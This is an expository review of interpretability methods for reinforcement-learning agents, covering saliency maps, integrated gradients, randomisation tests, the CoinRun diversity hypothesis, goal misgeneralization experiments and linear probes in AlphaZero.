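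The agents in this work also have memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame. In Pong, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else as the ball approached, "not even the ball". Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent relies on the game being deterministic and has overfitted to its opponent. That may be right, but the agent could also work out where the ball is from its hidden state, which contains information from earlier, unblurred frames. Blurring the ball for ten frames in a row would help distinguish the two explanations.

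Integrated gradients, the method that the CoinRun agent's designers chose, can start from a hidden layer. Write the value estimate as V(x) = F(A(x)), where A computes the layer's activations and F is the rest of the network. The method scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual size, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the activation:

attribution_i = A_i(x) · ∫ ∂F/∂a_i (α·A(x)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

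By the chain rule, the derivative of F(α·A(x)) with respect to α is the sum over i of A_i(x) · ∂F/∂a_i. Adding up all the attributions therefore gives the integral of that derivative from 0 to 1, which is the total change in F along the path:

Σ attribution_i = F(A(x)) − F(0) = V(x) − F(0)

Integrated gradients handles outputs that have levelled off by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. Suppose F depends on one activation, rises in step with it up to 1 and is flat beyond that. At an activation of 2, the ordinary gradient is 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in activation, 2, gives 1, which equals F(2) − F(0). The designers approximated the integral with ten values of α, the fraction of the distance along the path.

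The attributions explain only how the value estimate differs from F(0), the estimate when all of the layer's activations are zero. In the CoinRun agent, F(0) is of the same order of magnitude as the average value, so positive attributions can be read as good news about the level and negative ones as bad news. A different baseline would give different attributions. The attributions are guaranteed to add up to the total difference, but this doesn't mean that each one corresponds to something that could be confirmed in the game.

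### Which output, and when

For a classifier, there is usually one obvious output to explain, the score of the label it chose. A DQN agent's output for an action mixes two quantities,

Q(s, a) = V(s) + advantage(s, a)

where V(s) reflects how good the situation is and the advantage how much better this action is than the agent's usual play. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 8, and hiding the displayed score lowers them to 7, 6 and 5. A map of Q for the chosen action will highlight the score, because hiding it costs 3 points. A map of the advantage will leave it blank, because the first action is still better than the others by the same margins. Both maps are correct, but only the second is about why the agent chose that action.

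A researcher can map an actor-critic agent's policy and value separately. Greydanus and colleagues found that the two generally highlight very different regions.

The researcher also has to choose which time step to map. In one of the CoinRun agent's rare failures, an enemy moved in front of a saw while the character was in the air. The agent, which has no memory, steered too far to the right and couldn't avoid the saw when it reappeared. A map of the last frame before the collision would probably highlight the saw, but the mistake happened earlier, in frames where the saw was hidden and a map couldn't highlight it. An unlucky draw from the policy's action probabilities also often contributed to the agent's failures, and while a map can explain why an action had a probability of 3 per cent, it can't explain why that action was drawn.

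To find steps worth examining, the designers looked for actions with an unusually high or low estimated advantage. This led them to two errors. The coin-like background shape raised the value estimate from 95 to 98 per cent, and the crouching character that the network mistook for a saw lowered it from 94 to 85 per cent. Attribution then showed which part of the frame was responsible. This is a good use of attribution, since the change in value was already known and the map only had to locate its source. Both errors lasted a single step and didn't affect the agent's actions.

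### Turning a map into a prediction

Claims based on saliency maps often go beyond what the maps show. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited saliency methods for agents and found 46 claims based on maps, in 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims did more than describe where the map was bright, and proposed what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver in Seaquest but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

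Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims based on saliency maps in a falsifiable form: a particular feature is salient, so the agent has learned a particular representation, which leads to a particular behaviour. They tested three such claims using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters change the game's state directly. Blurring pixels can create a frame that the game would never draw, but moving an object in the game's state and letting the game draw the frame avoids this problem. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar and made three kinds of saliency map, using gradients, blurring and the masking of whole objects.

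In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel at one side so the ball can bounce above the wall. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel when the experimenters shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the pattern.

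This refutes the general claim about tunnels, but the map may still have been correct, because the agent may have responded to that tunnel in that place. The error would then be to infer that the agent has the concept of a tunnel from the fact that one region mattered at one moment.

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the saliency maps kept highlighting the displayed score. Perhaps the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. The experimenters changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every so often, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. In 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each change, the agent's reward differed from normal every time, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to normal. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04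 to 0.27, and only one of these correlations was statistically significant.

Tampering with the score changed how well the agent played, so the map was right to mark the score as important. But the map looked nearly the same whether the agent was playing normally or failing, so it gave no information about how the agent used the score.

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player because the agent has learned to watch for nearby ones. People who watched the videos had this impression, but over 1,000 recorded frames, four of the five enemies showed no notable pattern of this kind. The fifth did tend to be more salient when it was nearer (r = −0.28). When the experimenters moved the enemies themselves, none of the correlations was distinguishable from zero. The estimated slope for the fifth enemy was still about as steep, at −0.011 compared with −0.008 in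 the recorded frames, but it was much noisier. The experiment therefore does not rule out a weak effect, as Atrey and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not support the strong effect that viewers thought they saw.

### Testing maps against the network

A map can also fail to reflect the network's computation at all. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for this in image classifiers, which replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and tests whether the map changes. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

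Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested whether the maps from five perturbation methods change when the agent's weights are randomized. They used DQN agents for four Atari games and 1,000 frames from each game. Most of the maps changed considerably, but those from Greydanus and colleagues' blur method stayed fairly similar when the output layer's weights were randomized, even though that layer determines which action the agent chooses.

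Huber and colleagues traced the maps' weak dependence on the output layer to the formula for computing saliency. The maps depended much more on that layer when they measured only the chosen action's output instead of the squared change in all outputs. Painting the region black instead of blurring it made little difference.

A short calculation suggests why. The output layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a table of weights W. If blurring a region changes those activations by Δ, the outputs change by WΔ. For n actions and random, independent weights with mean 0 and variance σ²,

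average of ‖WΔ‖² = n · σ² · ‖Δ‖²

The saliency is then roughly proportional to ‖Δ‖², the size of the change in the previous layer, whatever the random weights are. With only one output, the saliency depends much more on how Δ aligns with that output's weights. The value map in the original method uses one output, so it should suffer less from this problem. Huber and colleagues could not check this because their DQN agents had no separate value output.

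The randomisation check is a minimal test, so Huber and colleagues also measured how well each map ranks the pixels. Their insertion test starts with a fully hidden frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the screen, starting with the ones the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly, which makes the area under the curve large. They hid pixels with either black or random noise, and measured both the Q-value and the advantage. The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man. Q-values are relative to the Q-value of the full frame, and the last column is for maps with random rankings.

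| Output and hidden pixels | Black squares | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

RISE hides many random parts of the frame and averages the results. SARFA highlights regions that affect the chosen action in particular and ignores changes that affect all actions alike. SARFA did best on the advantage when the hidden pixels were black, while covering parts of the frame with black squares did best on the Q-value. Consistent with this, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the displayed score, while maps from the other methods regularly did.

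The two winners, which had both used black to make their maps, fell below a random ranking when the test used noise instead of black. When Huber and colleagues made the maps with grey squares, the Q-value result under noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but performance under black dropped to about the level of a random map. SARFA's results changed in the same way when it used blur instead of black. A map therefore partly shows how the network reacts to one particular kind of damage, and researchers have to choose that kind for every game. Black is a natural choice in many Atari games because the background is mostly black, so covering an enemy with black more or less deletes it.

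These results probably overstate the methods' performance slightly, since Huber and colleagues had tuned them with the same insertion test, on ten frames. Still, no method did well on all four versions. For the advantage under noise, none beat the random map in Frostbite or Space Invaders. The results also varied widely between frames. The 3.08 for black squares has a standard deviation of 3.2, so a good average is weak evidence that the map of any one frame is good.

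### Untested maps and a known machine

Researchers still publish maps of agents without such checks. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five agents on ten CoinRun levels for a million steps each. Two were ordinary DQN and PPO agents, and the other three also received rewards for curiosity. Pandev made maps at five stages of training with Grad-CAM and with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output back through the layers to the pixels. The maps of one curious agent reportedly settled on platform edges and collectibles, while the DQN agent's stayed diffuse and often misplaced.

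The experiment doesn't test whether either agent used the highlighted regions. The only relevant number seems to conflict with the description of the agents, since Grad-CAM coverage was highest for the supposedly focused agent, at 37.6 per cent, and lowest for the supposedly diffuse DQN agent, at 28.1 per cent. The maps from step 0 come from untrained networks, so Pandev could easily have run a crude version of the randomisation check, but compares the stages only by eye. Agents can also memorise ten levels, so the maps may be weak evidence about agents that play CoinRun well.

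Another way to test attribution methods is to apply them to a system whose workings people already know. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, June 2026) proposes the Atari console for this purpose. It cites a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502 microprocessor, on which the console's processor is based. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but didn't reveal how the chip works.

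A digital console has no gradients for gradient methods to use, because its bits are either 0 or 1. Maier and colleagues wrote two emulators that run forwards exactly as the original does, but use smooth approximations of each step to compute gradients. Both emulators reproduced the reference emulator's memory and screen exactly on all 64 games tested.

Maier and colleagues' one demonstration uses Space Invaders, in which the joystick moves a cannon sideways. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero, because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number and a tiny push doesn't change it. A saliency map based on that gradient would show the joystick having no effect. After they replaced the whole-number step with a smooth version, all of the gradient for a push to the right fell on the cannon. When they worked backwards from a cannon that should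 move right, they got +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which is correct.

So far, this only shows that the console can serve as a test. Maier and colleagues have not used it to rank attribution methods or connected it to a trained agent. Knowing the correct attributions for the console would also not provide the correct ones for the agent's network. A method might therefore succeed on the console and still fail on a trained network, though failure on a machine whose workings are known would be a reason to doubt the method.

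### Strange attributions in CoinRun

The CoinRun agent's attributions seem to differ from those of a typical classifier in two respects. First, they are more concentrated. After NMF had reduced the value attributions to four directions, each frame had 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 combinations of position and direction. In one example frame, the top ten combinations accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total absolute attribution. This would fit the designers' idea that the network relies on pixel shortcuts. The designers had to spread the attributions over neighbouring positions to make them easy to see, so the patches in their displays are larger than the areas of high attribution.

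Coins usually have positive attributions and enemies negative ones, but there are odd exceptions. In the same frame, the direction that detects saws had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. The designers' best guess is that this is due to collinearity, which means that two things always occur together, so the data can't determine how much each contributes.

The coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every CoinRun level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 per cent when they come into view. The network could add 1 per cent for each, add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall, or ignore the coin and add 2 per cent for the wall. All three networks would give the same estimates on every training level, so training performance can't show which one was learned.

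| Contribution of coin, wall | Both visible | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3, −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0, +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

A perfect attribution method would report −1 for the wall in the middle row. This would accurately describe the network, but a reader would probably conclude that the agent treats walls as dangerous. The −1 causes no error in the value function in any situation the agent has encountered, because the coin's +3 always makes up for it. Collinearity is harder to avoid for agents than for classifiers because the agent's own behaviour adds correlations. For instance, if the agent always jumps at the same distance from a saw, the saw's position and the character's upward speed will be correlated in its frames.

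The two right-hand columns show that the networks can be told apart by placing a coin where there is no wall or a wall where there is no coin.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided saws and enemies competently, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues something other than the goal that earned it reward in training.

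In an earlier post about the same project, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) applied the original CoinRun agent's public attribution tools to levels with moved coins. On these levels, the coin generally had no positive attribution to the value. The agent's coin direction does have a positive attribution on normal levels, which would naturally suggest that the agent wants the coin. They also factorised the attributions from the new levels and found coins among the top examples for several directions, mixed with saws or coloured ground, whereas one direction had clearly detected coins on normal levels. jbkjr and Langosco considered these results somewhat inconclusive.

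Jacob Hilton, who had led the work on the original agent, commented under the post. He agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out several complications in the attribution analysis. The agent was trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares that show the agent's velocity. In those levels, scenery filled the top left corner where the squares would have been. This, rather than the coin, may have caused some of the change in the attributions.

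jbkjr and Langosco had also used the new levels for two purposes, to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. The old coin direction might still have had some attribution on these levels, just too little for the factorisation to pick it out. Hilton suggested keeping the directions from normal levels and computing only the attributions on the new ones.

Even a real drop in attribution would have two possible causes, because integrated gradients multiply an activation by an average gradient. The early layers may respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, in which case the network partly fails to detect it. Or the later layers may give the same response less weight, in which case the network detects the coin but the value hardly depends on it. Both can happen together. For example, if a coin's activation falls from 1 to 0.5 and the average gradient from 0.03 to 0.02, its attribution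 falls from 0.03 to 0.01. Hilton thought a mixture likely and suggested checking.

The original agent mistakenly raised its value estimate by three points for a background shape that looked like a coin. This is slight evidence that coins affected the estimate, but the shape was next to a wall, so the mistake doesn't show what effect a coin would have alone.

Langosco and colleagues first tried gradient maps of the value on their own agents. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The signs of the attributions were hard to interpret, and saws sometimes appeared to raise the value, so the researchers used only the size of the attributions. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might matter too.

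Comparing the average value estimate with and without a coin in view, over 950 images from different stages of the levels, gave a clearer answer. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than earlier, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This matches the bottom row of the table, in which the wall accounts for everything.

The policy in these agents had learned to move right, not to head for the wall. The researchers built levels in which the character can pass through the end wall. The value function had learned to predict success near the wall, and its estimate was highest just before it, so an agent that followed the value function would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. A perfect attribution of the value estimate would have identified the wall, but anyone relying on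 it to predict where the agent would go would have been wrong.

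## Experiments that vary the diversity of training

More varied CoinRun levels would separate the coin from the wall. "Understanding RL Vision" goes further and proposes that variety in training determines whether a network develops readable features at all. About 16 per cent of features were judged interpretable in agents trained on 1,000 levels or fewer, compared with 84 per cent in agents trained on 30,000 or more. The difference is large, but the experiment leaves several explanations open.

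### The diversity hypothesis

The diversity hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. Edges and colours are at a low level of abstraction, objects are higher, and relationships or expected events, such as an enemy about to block the way, are higher still.

The argument for "only if" is that an agent trained on few levels can succeed without learning features that generalise. Suppose an agent trains for 2 billion steps and an average episode takes 200, so it plays 10 million episodes. With 100 training levels, it plays each one about 100,000 times and can learn to recognise individual levels. A filter that responds to one particular hill in the background may then predict success as well as a filter that detects saws. With 100,000 levels, the agent plays each one only about 100 times, and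 a filter is much more useful if it responds to something that recurs across levels. In CoinRun, saws, coins, enemies and platforms recur, and people can easily name them.

A feature that works on every level of a game isn't necessarily easy to interpret. It could be a mixture of colours and shapes that nobody has a word for. A feature that works on only one level could also be easy to describe, if the interpreter has seen that level.

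The designers make a weaker claim for the "if" half, which they don't expect to hold strictly because a feature also has to be relevant to the task. If the backgrounds varied endlessly but never affected play, the agent would not need to learn to tell them apart. The designers still expect the "if" half to hold very often in practice, because a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalisation.

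The hypothesis came from the observation that almost all the readable features were in the third of the five convolutional layers. That layer locates objects, and CoinRun's level generator randomises their positions. The game varies much less at lower levels of abstraction, where it has only a handful of visual patterns, and at higher levels, where it follows a few simple rules. The layers before and after the third are correspondingly harder to read.

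This match is suggestive, but people also describe the game in terms of objects, so they might find object detectors easiest to label regardless of what the generator varied. A better test would be to vary the rules, such as the strength of gravity, from level to level and see whether the later layers become easier to interpret.

### Agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels

To test the hypothesis, the designers first trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly during play, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps were left in each level. The features behind the estimate responded mainly to irrelevant background objects, much as the Ninja agent used a black background to recognise a short level.

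They then trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. They applied NMF to each agent's value attributions to pick out eight features. Two researchers, who were not told how many levels each agent had trained on, independently scored how consistently each feature focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table gives averages calculated from the published data, with the lowest and highest of the four scores for each number of levels.

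| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

All 14 agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so their performance in training gives no hint of these differences.

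The two researchers often disagreed widely about the same agent. For one of the two agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. For the second agent, the scores were 15 and 3.75 per cent. Without the score of 52.5, the average for 100 levels would be 9 per cent instead of 20, and the apparent drop between 100 and 300 levels would disappear. Neither researcher consistently gave higher scores. With 10,000 levels, the first researcher scored one agent higher than the second researcher did (90 against 56 per cent) and the other agent lower (54 against 73).

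This disagreement is too small to explain the overall trend. The lowest score among agents trained on at least 30,000 levels is 70 per cent, well above the highest score among agents trained on at most 1,000.

#### Interpretability and generalisation

As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the share of unseen levels the agents completed rose from 63 to 74 per cent, but their features became no easier to interpret. This seems to count against the idea that generalisation produces interpretable features. The conflict may partly come from measuring improvement in percentage points rather than as a proportional fall in failures. The failure rate on unseen levels fell from 37 to 26 per cent, a factor of only 1.4. It then fell by a factor of 2.6 between 1,000 and 3,000 levels, and by 3.9 between 3,000 and 10,000. Interpretability rose most over the same two steps, by 21 and 33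 points. It may therefore follow the proportional fall in failures, or it may rise only once there are too many levels to memorise, but seven settings are too few to tell which.

An agent that completes three quarters of unseen levels probably has some detectors that work on them. The method may have missed these detectors because it selected features by their effect on the value estimate. If the value function has memorised how long each level takes, background features will dominate the table of attributions, even if the policy uses a working saw detector. This is plausible because Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic's features carry more information about the training level than a separate actor's. Repeating the factorisation with attributions to the policy could test this explanation.

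The scoring criteria also partly measure generalisation, not just interpretability. The researchers gave a feature a lower score if background objects affected the value estimate, since these should be irrelevant. But an agent that has memorised its levels may have a feature that always responds to the same hill and raises the estimate because the end of that level is near. That feature has a clear meaning, yet it counts as less interpretable under these criteria. Asking people to describe each feature and then predict its activation on new frames would measure how well they understand it, without penalising features that don't help on other levels.

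The designers also point out that the researchers could partly guess the number of levels from graphs of the value estimate, which are smoother when the agent has memorised the time left. They add that the researchers found the scoring tedious and stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces selection bias. The designers call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

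The weights of these agents are public, so other people could repeat the scoring without training new agents. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a refutation as of 2026.

If the result holds more widely, it matters for much of the research on Procgen. Garcin and colleagues, for example, used the benchmark's easy setting, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps. In the CoinRun experiment, agents trained on 100 or 300 levels had few interpretable features. The comparison is rough, because the two versions of CoinRun differ and other Procgen games may need more or fewer levels. Still, someone who fails to find interpretable features in an agent trained on a few hundred levels should try more levels before concluding that the method doesn't work.

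### Robot arms with randomised visuals

The number of levels mainly changes how varied the layouts are. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) varied the appearance of the scene instead. Its agents learned to move a simulated robot arm to a red ball, using a 64×64 camera image, and received a reward only for reaching it. For half of the agents, the simulator changed the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every step. The study trained 40 agents, five for each of the eight combinations of arm (Fetch or Jaco), randomisation (on or off) and data on the arm's joints (provided or not).

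Randomised visuals made the agents less dependent on a shortcut. Jaco agents trained with fixed visuals reached the ball in more than 99 per cent of tests. Adding a red cube as wide as the ball cut their success to about 27 per cent, apparently because they looked for any large patch of red. Jaco agents trained with randomised visuals and joint data still succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

Dai and colleagues also found changes in the filters when they optimised images for the best agent in each combination. The images were simpler and more colourful for agents trained with fixed visuals. For agents trained with randomised visuals, the first-layer images had higher contrast and looked more like edge detectors, while the second-layer images resembled the red ball with blue-green around it.

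To measure this without relying on appearance, they split each filter into spatial frequencies, which correspond to stripes of different widths and directions. If p(u, v) is the share of the filter's power at one frequency, its power spectral entropy is

H = −Σ p(u, v) · log p(u, v)

A filter with a single regular stripe pattern has power at only two frequencies, one the mirror image of the other, so its entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.7. A random 8×8 filter spreads its power over all 64 frequencies, so its entropy is close to the maximum, log 64 ≈ 4.2.

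Filters from agents with randomised visuals tended to have lower entropy, which means more spatial structure. The share of filters below any given entropy differed between the two groups by at most 25 percentage points in the first layer and 4 in the second. The first-layer difference has a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻²⁷, but this overstates the evidence, because the test treats every filter as a separate observation when filters in the same network develop together and there were only 40 networks. Entropy also misses some structure. Dai and colleagues point out that a filter that detects one small spot has an almost flat spectrum, so it looks nearly random. A detector for a small pattern of pixels, such as the one the CoinRun agent may use for coins, could look random for the same reason.

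#### Structure and readability

Spatial structure doesn't guarantee that people can interpret a network. Images optimised for the value and policy outputs were largely uninterpretable with or without randomisation. One of the agents with randomised visuals seemed to have several dead filters in its first layer. The optimised image for one of these filters was almost black, but removing the filter lowered the agent's success rate from 81 to 72 per cent.

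The task also mattered. Jaco agents had structured second-layer filters even when they trained with fixed visuals. Their task was harder, partly because the ball could appear anywhere in a three-dimensional space instead of only on a table. Differences in task difficulty may help explain why generated artwork didn't improve the optimised images for CoinRun, a visually undemanding game. The CoinRun designers suggested that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires, which would make the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. Without an independent measure of what the task requires, anyone could explain a failure by saying that the training wasn't diverse in the right way.

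More variety also made the agents rely more on memory. Dai and colleagues tested the Fetch agents that received no joint data by fixing their memory at its average value. Success fell from 98 to 66 per cent for agents trained with randomised visuals, and from 100 to 99 per cent for those trained with fixed visuals. Since memory makes agents harder to interpret, varied training could make the first layer easier to interpret but the network as a whole harder to interpret.

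Randomisation did not always produce general skills either. Jaco agents trained on randomised visuals without joint data performed almost perfectly with those visuals, but succeeded only 65 per cent of the time with the simulator's plain ones. Dai and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the randomised visuals.

### Grouping frames by meaning or by appearance

If varied training leads to more general features, a network should group frames by what is happening in them instead of by how they look. Researchers call this semantic clustering, and they can look for it by compressing a layer's activations into two dimensions and seeing which frames end up close together.

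Atari games are poorly suited to this test because their scenes hardly vary, so situations with the same meaning also tend to look the same. In Seaquest, for example, every frame with low oxygen shows an almost empty meter in the same place. A network that has learned what low oxygen means would group these frames together, but so might a program that only compares pixels.

In Procgen games, similar situations more often look different on screen. In CoinRun, for example, a character can be about to jump over a saw in front of quite different backgrounds and platforms. If the agent's activations for those frames are close together, overall pixel similarity is a less likely explanation. For this reason, researchers have used Procgen to study agents whose network has a built-in clustering module.

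Even there, the test needs a baseline, because the CoinRun character is always in the centre of the screen and has only a few poses, so two frames of a jump share some pixels whatever the level looks like. Clustering the raw frames, or the activations of an untrained network, would show how much of the grouping comes from appearance. A built-in module could also encourage clusters that an ordinary agent wouldn't have, so the analysis should include agents without the module. Grouping by meaning would count as evidence for the diversity hypothesis only if it also became clearer as the number of training levels rose.

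Dai and colleagues compared robot agents trained with and without randomised visuals. They recorded activations under several test conditions, such as dim light or a reflective floor, and measured how thoroughly frames from different conditions mixed. In the recurrent layer of the agents given joint data, randomised visuals raised this entanglement score from 0.45 to 1.15 for Fetch and from 0.66 to 1.37 for Jaco. These agents' activations therefore depended less on the appearance of the scene. Semantic clustering also requires a layer to sort frames by something useful, such as where the ball is, and a layer could mix the test conditions thoroughly without doing so.

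### Separating diversity from generalisation

The CoinRun experiment changed only the number of levels, but generalisation improved at the same time. The designers think that diversity leads to generalisation, which leads to readable features. Good evidence supports the first step. For example, when Cobbe and colleagues used Procgen levels in a fixed order, agents rarely got past the twentieth level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduced HackAtari, which contains more than 200 variations on Atari tasks. Changes that are trivial for people, such as new colours or simpler game dynamics, often made trained agents fail. Neither study measured whether varied training makes features easier to interpret, so neither supports the second step.

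Researchers could test that step by improving generalisation without adding levels. Dai and colleagues mention earlier work in which standard regularisation techniques, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, improved generalisation to a limited extent. A researcher could train two sets of agents on the same 1,000 CoinRun levels, one with regularisation and one without, and have people score their features without seeing the value graphs. If the agents that generalise better also have more readable features, then agents can develop such features without more diverse levels.

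*Witness* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning on fixed puzzle levels also improved a model's performance on unseen levels with the same rules. It concludes that more varied levels weren't needed and that the work could concentrate on varying the rules. But the model could already complete between about one and four levels per game before this training, so unlike the CoinRun agents, it didn't have to learn everything from those levels. It would be useful to know whether such a model's features are interpretable, since it generalises without varied levels. The CoinRun designers also wonder whether sufficiently large networks might develop interpretable features without diverse training.

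The number of levels is also a crude measure of diversity. In all 100,000 levels of the CoinRun experiment, the coin was at the end of the level. The original agent still had a feature that people could easily label "coin", but no such feature stood out on levels where the coin had been moved. A feature can therefore look clear on training frames without generalising, which weakens the argument that features are readable because they generalise.

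The researchers who moved the coin also trained a series of agents that differed in how often the coin was placed at random during training. The more often it was, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. Comparing these agents would test the diversity hypothesis more precisely than the original experiment did, because only the coin's position becomes more varied. If the hypothesis is right, agents trained with more random placement should develop a separate feature that detects the coin anywhere in the level, while the features for saws and enemies should stay about as easy to interpret as before.

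## Probes for concepts and for future moves

With a probe, the researcher chooses a quantity, such as how safe a king is, and tests whether it can be read from the network's activations. Feature visualisation and dictionary learning instead produce features that a person must then name. Researchers have used probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero and future moves in networks that play chess and Sokoban. A network may not use everything that a probe can read from it, so several of these studies also changed the activations to test whether the network used the information.

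### Linear probes and concept vectors

A linear probe calculates a score for each possible answer k from a layer's activations g,

score_k = w_k · g + b_k

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights w_k and constants b_k and leaves the network alone. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one could work out the answer by itself, even from raw pixels.

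A layer never contains information that the input lacked. McGrath and colleagues compare this with encrypting a photograph, which preserves its contents but makes them much harder to understand. A linear probe therefore measures how easy it is to read a quantity off a layer with a weighted sum.

Probes for concepts come from research on image classifiers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" score, you first collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, record a layer's activations for both sets, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

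The next step measures how the output responds to that direction. In the notation of *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), slightly simplified, the sensitivity for a photograph x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra score. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Because it counts only signs, a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. It also inherits a weakness of gradient saliency maps, since S can be zero when the output has levelled off.

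*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a statistical test that compares the score with the scores of random vectors. It also warns that a concept vector may have a different effect in another layer, mix several concepts, or depend on position. Position matters in CoinRun, where one combination of channels responds both to coins and to the velocity square in the corner of the screen.

### What a probe needs on an agent

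A game program can automatically label frames, including with what happens later in the game. To test whether a Sokoban agent represents where it will push a box, a researcher lets the agent finish the level and then labels the earlier frames with where the box went. These labels depend on the agent's policy, so another agent on the same level may need different ones.

Probes can also predict labels about the future for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. If a corridor's only exit is on the right, a probe could predict from the raw frame that a box in it will go right. Researchers therefore train a second probe on the network's input, and attribute only the difference in accuracy to the network's processing. But even an untrained network spreads its input over many more numbers, which can make the labels easier to separate. A probe on a randomly initialised network controls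 for this, and a probe trained on random labels shows whether the probe is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels.

How researchers split their data into training and test sets matters more for game frames than for photographs, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If they train on a random 80 per cent of frames and test on the rest, 96 per cent of test frames have at least one neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.2²). Neighbouring frames usually share the same future too, so a probe can do well by memorising how each episode ended. Splitting the data by episode prevents this, and splitting by level is better still if the agent plays the same level repeatedly.

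### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network receives 119 grids that encode the current position, the seven before it and details such as castling rights. In training, AlphaZero plays against itself and uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. The network's policy is then adjusted towards the move probabilities from the search, and its value estimate towards the result of the game.

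McGrath and colleagues probed this network for concepts that chess players already use. Many came from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and they programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. They took positions from 100,000 human games, trained most probes on 100,000 of those positions, and tested them on another 30,000. Using human games kept the positions the same at every stage of AlphaZero's training, even as its play changed.

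They sampled single positions, not whole games, so a game could contribute to both sets. This probably made little difference, because the average game contributed only about one training position.

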